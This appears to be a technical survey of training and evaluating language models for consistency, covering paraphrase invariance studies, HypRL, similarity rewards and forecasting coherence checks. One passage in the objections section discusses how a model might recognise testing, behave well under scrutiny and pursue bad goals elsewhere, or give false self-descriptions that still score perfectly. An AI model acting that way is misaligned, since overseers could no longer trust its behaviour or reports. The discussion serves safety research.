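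As with the two copies of a program, the replies have to come from separate runs. If both wordings appeared in one conversation, the model could look at its first answer while writing its second, and the score would tell us little about what it says to two users who ask separately. For separate runs the probabilities multiply, so the expected pair score is

sum over y₁ and y₂ of p(y₁ | x₁) · p(y₂ | x₂) · s(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂).

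Pres and colleagues propose a general recipe for the pair score s. The designer chooses a relation R between prompts and a relation S between responses, and asks that S hold whenever R does:

s = −1 if R(x₁, x₂) holds and S(y₁, y₂) does not,
s = 0 otherwise.

In the startup example, R holds if the prompts give the same facts and differ only in the gain or loss wording, and S holds if the replies make the same recommendation. Unrelated prompts always score 0.

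S can be a relation other than sameness. In one of the paper's examples, a model that learns the "fact" that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period. Here R holds if the two statements contradict each other, and S holds if the model's verdicts on them do.

The method also works for more than two runs. To test calibration, an evaluator can ask a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, have it answer the question many times, and score its estimate against the share of correct answers. Unlike a check for matching answers, this score requires an answer key.

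### Three ways to train with it

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine the pair score with an ordinary objective L, such as imitating example responses.

With a hard constraint, developers maximise L only over models that never violate the relation. According to the paper, ordinary gradient training generally cannot enforce this, so developers would have to filter responses as the model generates them. Suppose a model answers "invest" 70% of the time under both wordings. Before replying to a user, the software could answer both wordings and retry until the two answers match. The matching answer would be "invest" 84% of the time (0.49 out of 0.58). The filter compares answers only within each user's session, so two users who ask separately would still get opposite advice 26% of the time, down from 42% without the filter.

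With a soft constraint, training maximises L + λ · (expected pair score), where λ sets the weight given to consistency. Reinforcement learning can optimise this objective directly by including the pair score in the reward.

Posterior regularisation finds the consistent distribution closest to the model's current one and moves the model towards it. The objective is L minus the KL divergence between the two distributions. The printed formula adds the divergence, which would reward distance, but the description in words makes clear that it should be subtracted. In practice, developers usually sample responses, keep those that satisfy the relation, and fine-tune the model on them.

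Suppose a model answers "invest" 80% of the time under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording. If we pair one reply to each wording, both replies are "invest" in 32% of pairs and "don't invest" in 12%. If we keep only these pairs, "invest" makes up 73% of the answers to each wording. A model that reproduces these proportions treats the wordings alike after one round, but it still answers each wording in a separate run, so two runs disagree 40% of the time. Later rounds only make the model more certain. Each one squares the odds of "invest", so its probability under both wordings rises to 88% after the second round and 98% after the third.

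### A score that moves with the policy

We can rewrite the expected pair score by first averaging over the replies to the second prompt:

sum over y₁ of p(y₁ | x₁) · [ sum over y₂ of p(y₂ | x₂) · s(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) ].

The bracket gives a number for each reply to the first prompt, as a per-response score does, but that number changes whenever the model's probabilities for the second prompt change. The exchange identity from the last section doesn't apply because it assumes that the scores stay fixed when we compare policies.

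If matching replies score 1 and others score 0, a reply's average score is the chance that the model gives the same answer to the other prompt. For the model at 80% and 40%, the scores start out as follows.

| Wording | Score of "invest" | Score of "don't invest" |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Training that takes small steps on both wordings at once at first lowers the chance of "invest" under the gain wording and raises it under the loss wording. The chance changes faster under the loss wording, where the two scores are further apart, and soon passes 50%. From then on, "invest" scores higher under both wordings, and training pushes both chances towards 100%.

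If the steps were large enough for each wording to switch entirely to its higher-scoring answer, the model would instead answer "don't invest" under the gain wording and "invest" under the loss wording. The scores would then reverse, and the next step would swap the answers back. Holding the answers to one prompt fixed while updating the other avoids this, and Pres and colleagues suggest a similar alternating procedure for a variant of posterior regularisation. In our example, updating the gain wording first leads to "don't invest" under both wordings, and updating the loss wording first leads to "invest" under both. The pair score doesn't measure which advice is better, so if L doesn't favour either answer, the result depends on the starting probabilities and the training schedule.

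Pres and colleagues compare this kind of training to a cooperative game in which each prompt is a separate player. The players share a reward but must choose without communicating, like drivers who all need to pick the same side of the road.

### Agreement rewards certainty

If the model answers "invest" with probability p under the gain wording and q under the loss wording, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

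| Chance of "invest", gain wording | Chance of "invest", loss wording | Expected agreement | Same distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | yes |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | no |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | yes |
| 90% | 70% | 66% | no |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |

The models in the first two rows get the same score, although only the first treats the wordings alike. If a model answers one wording at random, its agreement is 50% however it answers the other. The model at 90% and 70% scores higher than the model at 60% and 60%, even though its advice depends on the wording and the other model's doesn't.

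With any number of answers, we can split agreement into two parts. Write p₁(y) and p₂(y) for the chances of answer y under the two wordings. Then

agreement = ½ · sum of [ p₁(y)² + p₂(y)² ] − ½ · sum of [ p₁(y) − p₂(y) ]².

An agreement reward for replies to two wordings of a prompt has two parts. The first is the chance that two replies to the same wording match, averaged over the two wordings. The second subtracts a penalty for the gap between the distributions of replies to the two wordings. The reward therefore favors certainty as well as equal treatment of the wordings, and only a model that always gives the same answer gets the full reward.

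Converging on a single output is desirable if the requirement is "the same answer", but it is an unwanted side effect if the requirement is "the same distribution". For example, a model that writes short stories would learn to tell every user the same story.

A score for four runs removes the side effect. It uses two replies to each wording, with each reply to the gain wording paired with a different reply to the loss wording. The score adds a point for each pair that matches and subtracts a point for each wording whose two replies match. The expected score is minus the sum of [ p₁(y) − p₂(y) ]², which is 0 if the distributions are the same and negative otherwise. On average, the models at 50% and 50%, 60% and 60%, and 100% and 100% now tie, and all score higher than the model at 90% and 70%. Some of the training methods that Pres and colleagues cite also compare rates of behaviour rather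 than individual outputs.

The distinction matters for their account of bias. They want the distribution of responses to stay roughly the same when only the user's background changes. But they write S as a relation between two responses, which should "not predictably differ" with background. A judge who reads one pair of responses can tell that they differ, but not whether the difference is predictable.

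### Rewards from a HyperLTL formula

Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, set out rules for turning HyperLTL formulas into rewards, though they still carried out the translation by hand. Their system, HypRL, trains several agents whose runs have to fit together. In their leading example, a firefighter and a medic start in a corner of a three-by-three grid:

```
g h i
d e f
a b c
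```

A firefighter and a medic both start at a. There are fires at c, f and i, and victims at f and g. The firefighter must put out every fire and the medic must reach both victims. The two rescuers must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has been there.

With a hand-written reward for each event, the firefighter might take the shortest route through the fires, a–b–c–f–i. The medic could reach the victim at g in two moves, but would then be out of range, so the medic paces between a and d instead. Hsu and colleagues argue that ordinary methods miss better joint plans because they treat both agents' paths as universally quantified. Their formula says that for every run π of the firefighter there is a run π′ of the medic that fits it:

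∀π. ∃π′. (fire ∧ save ∧ near ∧ safe)

fire: F c_π ∧ F f_π ∧ F i_π
save: F f_π′ ∧ F g_π′
near: G (distance between π and π′ < 3)
safe: (¬c_π′ U c_π) ∧ (¬f_π′ U f_π) ∧ (¬i_π′ U i_π)

F means "at some step" and U means "until", so the first part of "safe" requires the medic to stay out of c until the firefighter reaches it.

HypRL first removes "there is" by Skolemisation, a standard step in logic. "For every π there is a fitting π′" is equivalent to "there is a function that maps every π to a fitting π′". The medic's policy serves as this function, so it can respond to what the firefighter has done.

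HypRL then replaces true and false with a number called robustness, which measures how far the runs are from breaking or meeting the formula. For the condition "distance < 3", robustness is 3 minus the distance. "At every step" takes the lowest value over the run, "at some step" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lowest of its parts. If the agents are 0, 2, 4 and 2 cells apart over four steps, the values are 3, 1, −1 and 1, so the robustness of "near" is the lowest of these, −1. Since "and" joins the four requirements, the reward at each step is the lowest of their robustness values, computed on the runs so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agents on this reward.

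Hsu and colleagues state as a theorem that the resulting policies maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. This needs some further assumption when outcomes are random. Suppose one plan succeeds 90% of the time with a robustness of 1 and otherwise fails with −10, for an average of −0.1. A second plan succeeds half the time with 1 and otherwise fails with −1, for an average of 0. Training would therefore select the second plan, even though it succeeds less often.

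The experiments gave mixed results. One required two agents to reach their goals on a map without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared the standard algorithm CQ-learning on its own, with a shield (a component that blocks unsafe moves), and with HypRL. The table shows average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | CQ-learning alone | With shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
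| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

HypRL reached the goals in far fewer steps on three maps. But on ISR and Pentagon it had at least as many collisions as CQ-learning alone (the differences are within the reported error), and each collision violates the formula it trained on.

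In the wildfire task on the small grid, HypRL took an average of 19 steps to put out the fires and 144 to reach the victims, compared with 33 and 787 for a hand-written reward. These are large improvements, but the shortest route through the fires takes only four moves. On a five-by-five grid, HypRL took 60 steps for the fires and 8,058 for the victims, while the hand-written reward in the main comparison failed to save the victims within 10,000 steps. Another hand-written reward, in the appendix, beat HypRL on both counts, with 31 and 7,058 steps.

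In Deep Sea Treasure, a diving game with a treasure collector and a driver, HypRL collected several times as much treasure as the baselines. But after 1,000 episodes, the standard algorithm PPO needed 40 steps to pass a treasure value of 30, while PPO with HypRL needed 184. HypRL also found more solutions to a domino-matching puzzle that no algorithm can solve in every case.

In the test closest to equal treatment, two agents shared one resource, and a formula limited the difference between their totals. By the end of training, each agent got about 40 to 45 units per episode, out of an ideal 50. One hand-written reward reached the ideal average but left a large gap between the agents.

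These results don't carry over directly to a language model's consistency with itself. HypRL learns one policy for each quantified run, and its agents can observe each other. It does not support agents that learn without global observations, which Hsu and colleagues list as a limitation. If we used HypRL on the startup question with one agent for each wording, the second agent could copy the first. A language model has to answer both wordings with the same policy, and it cannot see its answer to one user when it answers the other, so its answers can match only if training has already made them consistent.

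### Objections to training for consistency

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that a pair score only moves the difficulty, since the designer has to specify R and S and collect related prompts instead of specifying good responses. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing a consistent response, and that language models can judge consistency and generate the related prompts.

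This is plausible for rewordings, but S can be hard to get right even in simple cases. In the Meiji example, both statements are false, because Japan has had other emperors after Meiji and his reign came after the feudal period. A model that correctly rejects both gives the same verdict twice, so the relation penalises it. A better relation would be "the model must not accept both". A designer who tested only models that had learned the false fact would not notice the mistake.

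A model can also do well on many consistency scores by saying nothing definite. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either training for helpfulness at the same time or limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier policy. How well the first remedy works depends on λ, the number of points deducted for a contradiction. Suppose a grader gives a definite recommendation 7 points and "it depends" 6, and "it depends" contradicts nothing. While the model is evenly split between "invest" and "don't invest" on the other wording, a definite answer scores 7 − λ/2 on average, so hedging scores higher once λ exceeds 2. A model that always said "invest" would score higher than one that always hedged, but training might settle on hedging before the model learned to answer consistently.

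Consistency could also make a model less flexible where the right response depends on context. Pres and colleagues say that when consistency makes a model more robust, and when it makes it rigid, is an open empirical question. They think some loss of accuracy could be acceptable in exchange for a model that reliably explains its own behaviour. They concede that earlier attempts to build symmetries into a network's architecture often gained little and did worse than general architectures trained on more data. They reply that a pair score constrains only a model's behaviour, not its architecture. That answers the worry about speed and scale, but a wrongly chosen R would still force a model to ignore something it should attend to.

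The most speculative objection is that training for consistency could give a model a stable representation of itself. This may be the simplest way for the model to stay consistent across many contexts and to match its behaviour to its descriptions of that behaviour. Pres and colleagues say such a representation could help a model recognise when developers are training or testing it. If its goals were bad, it could then behave well under scrutiny and pursue them elsewhere. The researchers do not think this concern is decisive, but they want developers to test such models for situational awareness and deception. They also expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive.

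Neither side of this argument is based on an experiment with consistency training. The concern seems weaker for paraphrase invariance, since a model can give the same advice under two wordings without representing anything about itself. It is stronger for scores that compare a model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour. The developer can only score the behaviour they sample, so a model that acts differently outside training could get a perfect score with a false description. Pres and colleagues reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the constraints cover more situations, which makes the choice of situations as important as the score.

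## Paraphrase invariance

With x for the prompt of a run and y for the response, we can write the "same answer" form of paraphrase invariance as

∀π. ∀π′. R(x_π, x_π′) → S(y_π, y_π′),

where R holds if two prompts mean the same and S holds if two responses are equivalent. Studies with thousands of pairs usually leave most of these judgments to language models, so the results depend partly on how well those models judge meaning.

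Faghih and colleagues build on two earlier findings. Elazar and colleagues (2021), who created the ParaRel dataset, showed that pretrained language models often give inconsistent answers when a factual query is reworded. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

### How often a rewording changes the answer

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on random samples from four question sets. SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511) test factual knowledge, while GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152) contain math problems. Four of the models were OpenAI's, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the other nine were open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

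GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". The researchers discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged the two questions interchangeable and another model found that each entailed the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set.

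To compare the answers, four models labelled each reply to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three models gave it, including both OpenAI judges. For mathematics, the researchers compared final answers after converting equivalent forms, such as 0.25 and 1/4, to the same form. Deterministic decoding gave each wording a single answer.

The table shows two of their measures. A "changed label" means the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the rewordings. A "conflict" means a question received at least two different labels. Each cell gives the lowest, median and highest share of questions among the 13 models.

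| Question set | Changed label | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.8%, 15.7%, 21.8% | 4.2%, 33.8%, 47.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1%, 16.5%, 23.1% | 21.0%, 30.8%, 47.4% |
| GSM8K | 2.7%, 5.7%, 17.7% | 15.1%, 22.1%, 47.6% |
| MATH-500 | 4.1%, 8.4%, 23.3% | 6.3%, 14.6%, 31.8% |

Most of these label changes don't show up in average accuracy, which usually differed by less than five points between the original wording and the rewordings, and never by more than 7.3. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy, 16.9%, on the original wording and by majority vote over the rewordings. The label changed for 23.1% of questions, but accuracy stayed the same because the model lost as many correct answers as it gained.

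Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicts on 47.2% of SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% of the questions right, so most of its conflicts must be between wrong answers and refusals to answer. These figures miss some contradictions, because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect". Llama-3.1 8B had conflicts on only 4.2% of SimpleQA questions because it declined to answer 96% of them.

A stricter measure counts only the questions that a model answers correctly under every wording. For GPT-4.1, the results were as follows.

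| Question set | Correct on the original wording | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 84.6% |

The GSM8K row doesn't fit the 15.1% conflict rate in the main results. If GPT-4.1 was right on the original wording of 94% of the questions but on every wording of only 70%, at least 24% of the questions must have had conflicting labels. Figures in the appendix imply a rate of about 26%. The conflict rates for mathematics are therefore uncertain, and some are probably too low.

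Faulty rewordings could have the opposite effect, creating many false conflicts. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the pairs they reviewed, and each question had about eight rewordings. If a random 7.6% of rewordings changed the meaning, almost half of the questions would have at least one faulty rewording.

Faghih and colleagues tested this by requiring a second model to approve each rewording, which raised agreement with people on GSM8K to about 97.7%. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the share of changed labels fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. So a good part of the strongest models' apparent inconsistency on GSM8K may have come from the rewordings, but the weaker models' inconsistency looks real. They regard their results as a lower bound because real users' wordings vary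 more than the filtered ones. That is reasonable for the weaker models, but less clear for the strongest.

Larger models were generally more stable. On GSM8K, the share of changed labels fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 4.1% for the largest. All 13 models are well behind today's leading ones, so current rates may be lower. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped on average, but not in every case. For Qwen-3 8B, longer reasoning cut the share on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0% but raised it on SimpleQA from 16.3% to 20.2%.

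Models that failed on a question's original wording often answered at least one rewording correctly, which suggested having the model itself reword the question several times before answering. With this change, six of the seven models tested on SimpleQA got more answers right. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it guessed far more often instead of declining to answer.

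### Separating agreement from accuracy

Suppose two models answer 100 questions under two wordings, and both get 80 right under each wording. The first model fails on the same 20 questions each time and gives the same wrong answers. The second fails on 20 questions under the first wording and on a different 20 under the second.

| Model | Accuracy, first wording | Accuracy, second wording | Agreement |
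|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Different errors | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Scoring each response for correctness cannot distinguish these models, but accuracy does limit how inconsistent a model can be. If a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly under each wording, and a is at least one half, agreement between two wordings is at least 2a − 1. This minimum is 60% at 80% accuracy, 90% at 95% accuracy, and 100% for a model that is always right. A method that improves accuracy will therefore tend to improve consistency too, so it may be useful to check whether consistency improves by more than the accuracy gain explains.

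*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tests paraphrase invariance by using translations of a factual question into other languages as the rewordings. It compares a model that answers directly in the language of the question with several methods that take the model through other languages first. In one method, the model answers through each of a fixed set of languages, and a majority vote selects the final answer.

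The test sorts pairs of answers to the same question into three groups: both correct, one correct, and both wrong. It measures how often the answers in each group agree under the old method, then averages those rates, weighted by each group's share of pairs under the new method. The result is the consistency one would expect if the new method had changed only accuracy.

| Pair of answers | Share, old method | Share, new method | Agreement rate, old method |
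|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| One correct | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The old method's consistency is 49% (40 + 0 + 9). The new method's expected consistency is 66% (60 + 0 + 6). If we observe 72%, the gain in accuracy explains 17 points of the 23-point increase and leaves six unexplained.

The real results were similar. Direct answers agreed across languages 49.8% of the time. Answers chosen by the multilingual vote agreed 74.1% of the time, 6.0 points above the 68.1% predicted from accuracy alone. When the model chose a single language to work through, consistency was 70.8%, 4.3 points above what accuracy predicted. Diskind and colleagues conclude that their methods improve consistency itself. Their significance tests strongly support the extra gain, but standard tests of this kind treat pairs as independent, and here each question contributes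 many overlapping pairs.

The extra gain is less attractive than it sounds because it comes from wrong answers agreeing more often. If a question has one right answer, two correct answers always agree and a correct answer never agrees with a wrong one, so only pairs in which both answers are wrong can agree more often than before. In the invented example, the new method would have to repeat the same wrong answer in 60% of these pairs, up from 30%. The real gain should also come from repeated wrong answers, apart from errors by the model that judged the answers.

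A vote could produce this effect because the model works through the same set of languages whatever language the question is in, so the same wrong answer can win the vote each time. A vote also averages out random sampling. The consistency comparison did not include a vote over repeated answers in one language, which would have shown how much this averaging contributes. Predictable errors may still be useful to a developer who builds software on the model, but they are worse for a user who checks an answer by asking again in another language, because the second answer seems to confirm the mistake.

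### Are stable answers more often correct?

Asking a model again is a sensible check only if stable answers tend to be right. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested this on 26 models and six benchmarks, though only 16 models ran on all six. They put an irrelevant sentence before each question instead of rewording it. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" came before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and defined stability as 1 minus a normalised distance between the two distributions of answers.

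They compared this score with two simpler ones: agreement among repeated answers to one prompt, and agreement among answers to rewordings of it. The table shows how well each score separates correct from incorrect answers, averaged over 16 models. Each number is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

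| Benchmark | Added sentence | Same prompt repeated | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

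Stable answers were more often correct on every benchmark, though only slightly more often in statistics. Rewording the prompt was a little less informative than repeating it. Wu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes change a question's meaning when they reword it, a problem that also affected the GSM8K conflict rates.

Stability does not show that an answer is correct. Wu and colleagues identify questions on which the models' answers are stable but usually wrong, including a sizeable cluster in the statistics benchmark. They attribute these errors to misconceptions that the models share. Their score also compares distributions of answers, so a model that guesses evenly between two answers, with or without the extra sentence, would count as perfectly stable.

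The results also do not show that making a model more stable would make it more accurate. At present, a model's answers may be stable because it has learned them well. If developers reward stability directly, the model could become just as stable on questions whose answers it has not learned, and stable answers would then be a weaker sign of correctness.

### Training on a set of rewordings

The pair score from the last section extends to many rewordings. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this idea to systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. In these systems, different wordings can retrieve different documents, which is an extra source of inconsistency.

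Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to reworded TriviaQA questions scored 77.8 out of 100 for consistency, as judged by a model. When every wording came with the same documents, the score rose to 88.5. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 48.2 to 69.7. So differences in the documents caused a large part of the inconsistency, but Llama's answers still varied with the wording when the documents were the same.

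The training method adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. In the adapted version, the model writes g responses to each of n wordings. The reward for response j to wording i is its average similarity to all the responses to the other wordings:

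r(i, j) = 1 / [(n − 1) · g] · sum over u ≠ i and all m of sim(o_ij, o_um).

Here o_ij is the response being scored, and o_um is response m to another wording u. The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that two texts share.

Suppose a question has three wordings, the model gives four answers to each, and similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise.

| Wording | Sampled answers | Reward for A | Reward for B |
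|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A, B | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | A, A, B, B | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 3 | A, A, A, A | 0.625 | none sampled |

Training makes A more likely under the first two wordings. Under the third, all four rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The model moves towards A because A was already more common, whether or not A is right.

If the correct answer is known, the method can add a reward for accuracy:

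final reward = α · r(i, j) + γ · accuracy.

Suppose B is correct and accuracy is either 1 or 0. Under the second wording, B scores higher than A if γ is more than 0.75α. Similarity rewards can differ by at most α, so any γ above α guarantees that a correct response scores higher than a wrong response to the same wording. But the model can only learn from correct responses that it samples, so under the third wording, where B never appears, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

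With five wordings and six responses to each, the full calculation takes 720 comparisons per question, or 360 if the software computes each pair only once. To reduce this, the researchers compare each response with a random sample of the others, which gives the right reward on average. For example, sampling two other wordings and two responses from each takes 120 comparisons.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* reports that training made answers more consistent on six question-answering benchmarks, both when the documents were held fixed and when the whole system could vary. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, but for short questions the training rewarded accuracy as well as similarity, so the accuracy gains may not come from consistency alone. For questions that need long answers, the researchers trained without known answers, and consistency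 still improved.

A similarity reward is also riskiest for long answers. As with other consistency scores, a model can do well by repeating a generic answer. Answers that share most of their words can also differ in meaning. For example, BLEU would rate "You should invest in the startup" and "You should not invest in the startup" as similar. The researchers found that BLEU did as well in their tests as a measure of meaning that takes more compute, which suggests that such cases were uncommon there, but advice is a harder case because one word can reverse it.

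In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) used GRPO to train a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on groups of prompts asking for advice about investments and jobs. They treated the prompts in each group as equivalent, and started a fresh conversation for each prompt so that earlier replies could not affect later ones. They report that the trained model's answers varied less than the original model's.

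Prabhune and colleagues include prompts that differ in meaning in R, as well as rewordings. In one pair, both prompts ask which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, but one adds "I am a boy" and the other adds "I am a girl". They hold that this difference should not affect the advice. They exclude cases where personal details are relevant, such as a patient's age or pregnancy in a medical question.

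Their version of S is weaker than it may appear. They reward helpfulness and stability using entropy, a measure of how much information a response contains, and define consistency as equal expected information content across equivalent prompts. But "invest" and "don't invest" could have the same entropy, so a model that gave opposite advice under two wordings could still meet this definition.

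## Counterfactual consistency

Counterfactual consistency uses the same formula as paraphrase invariance, but S now specifies how the answers must differ. If the startup's chance of success drops from 60% to 5%, a model that recommended investing should probably stop recommending it. If the user asks "Should I keep my money?" instead of "Should I invest?", a yes should become a no. A model that says "yes" to everything would pass any paraphrase invariance test but fail both of these counterfactual tests.

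Researchers have studied two requirements of this kind. One is that answers to logically linked questions be consistent. For example, a model that assigns an event a 60% chance should assign its negation 40%. The other is that the reasons given in a model's explanation of an answer predict the model's behavior once someone removes those reasons.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, get around this by asking questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known rule, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks such a rule is wrong on at least one of the questions, though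 the check doesn't show which.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were tested on 380 forecasting questions with four checks. Each check measures violations on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives the share of cases with a violation above 0.2.

| Check | Requirement | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewordings get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
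| Monotonicity | For example, a predicted 100 m record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers asked the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many large discrepancies as when they reworded it.

GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a hint that complex checks will keep exposing errors as models improve. But part of the difference between the checks comes from the scoring. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 is enough to score 0.2, whereas a negation pair has to be off by 0.2 to get the same score.

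The method also works on systems that are better than any human grader. Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling rights does not change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, nearly always gave consistent evaluations under these changes, but in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

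Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten checks, putting each question to the model separately. Three of them, with F for the model's forecast, are:

F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q)
F(P) · F(Q given P) = F(P and Q)
F(P) = F(P given Q) · F(Q) + F(P given not Q) · (1 − F(Q))

A violation counted if it was at least about as bad as giving an event a 50% probability and its negation 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini violated the first of these rules 65% of the time, the second 41% and the third 47%. It failed the simple negation check 58% of the time.

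### What a bettor could win

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and trades at these prices. A bettor sells the model two tickets: one for $0.60 that pays $1 if the event happens, and one for $0.50 that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor collects $1.10, pays out $1, and keeps $0.10 whatever happens.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can make a Dutch book against a finite set of forecasts if and only if no probability distribution fits them all. Forecasts are called coherent if some distribution fits them all.

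*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists, because multiplying the stakes multiplies the loss. Comparing how incoherent models are requires a limit on the bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) caps the total stake at 1 and computes the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For the pair 0.6 and 0.5, this is 0.05, with half a unit staked on each ticket. This profit also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence, since at least one forecast has to move by 0.05 or more to make the pair coherent. Lowering both by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

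Paleka and colleagues use a different limit. Their bettor trades with an automated market maker that pays log p′ − log p to anyone who moves the price of a true statement from p to p′. Let a be the model's forecast for the event and b its forecast for the negation. If the bettor moves the prices to p and 1 − p, the profit is

2 · log p − log [a(1 − b)] if the event happens,
2 · log (1 − p) − log [(1 − a)b] if it doesn't.

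The guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal, which gives

−2 · log [ √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ].

When two forecasts that should sum to 1 are 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and makes a profit of 0.010. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss 1 by 0.10, but the profit is 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs 0.05. Paleka and colleagues want the second pair to count for more, which makes sense if forecasting 1% instead of 6% is a worse mistake than forecasting 60% instead of 55%.

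A Dutch book can need more than two forecasts. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The first two forecasts add up to 78.33%, so the three are inconsistent, although any two of them are compatible. No fixed number of forecasts is always enough to reveal an inconsistency. If exactly one of ten candidates must win and a model gives each of them 11%, the total is 110%, but any nine of the forecasts add up to 99% and are therefore compatible. In the terms of the first section, the negation check is 2-safety, while coherence across all possible questions is a safety hyperproperty but not k-safety for any k.

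### The same forecasts under the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows the sum of the scores for the event and its negation.

| Event | Negation | Coherent | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | no | 0.410 | 0.610 |
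| 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | yes | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | no | 0.410 | 0.610 |

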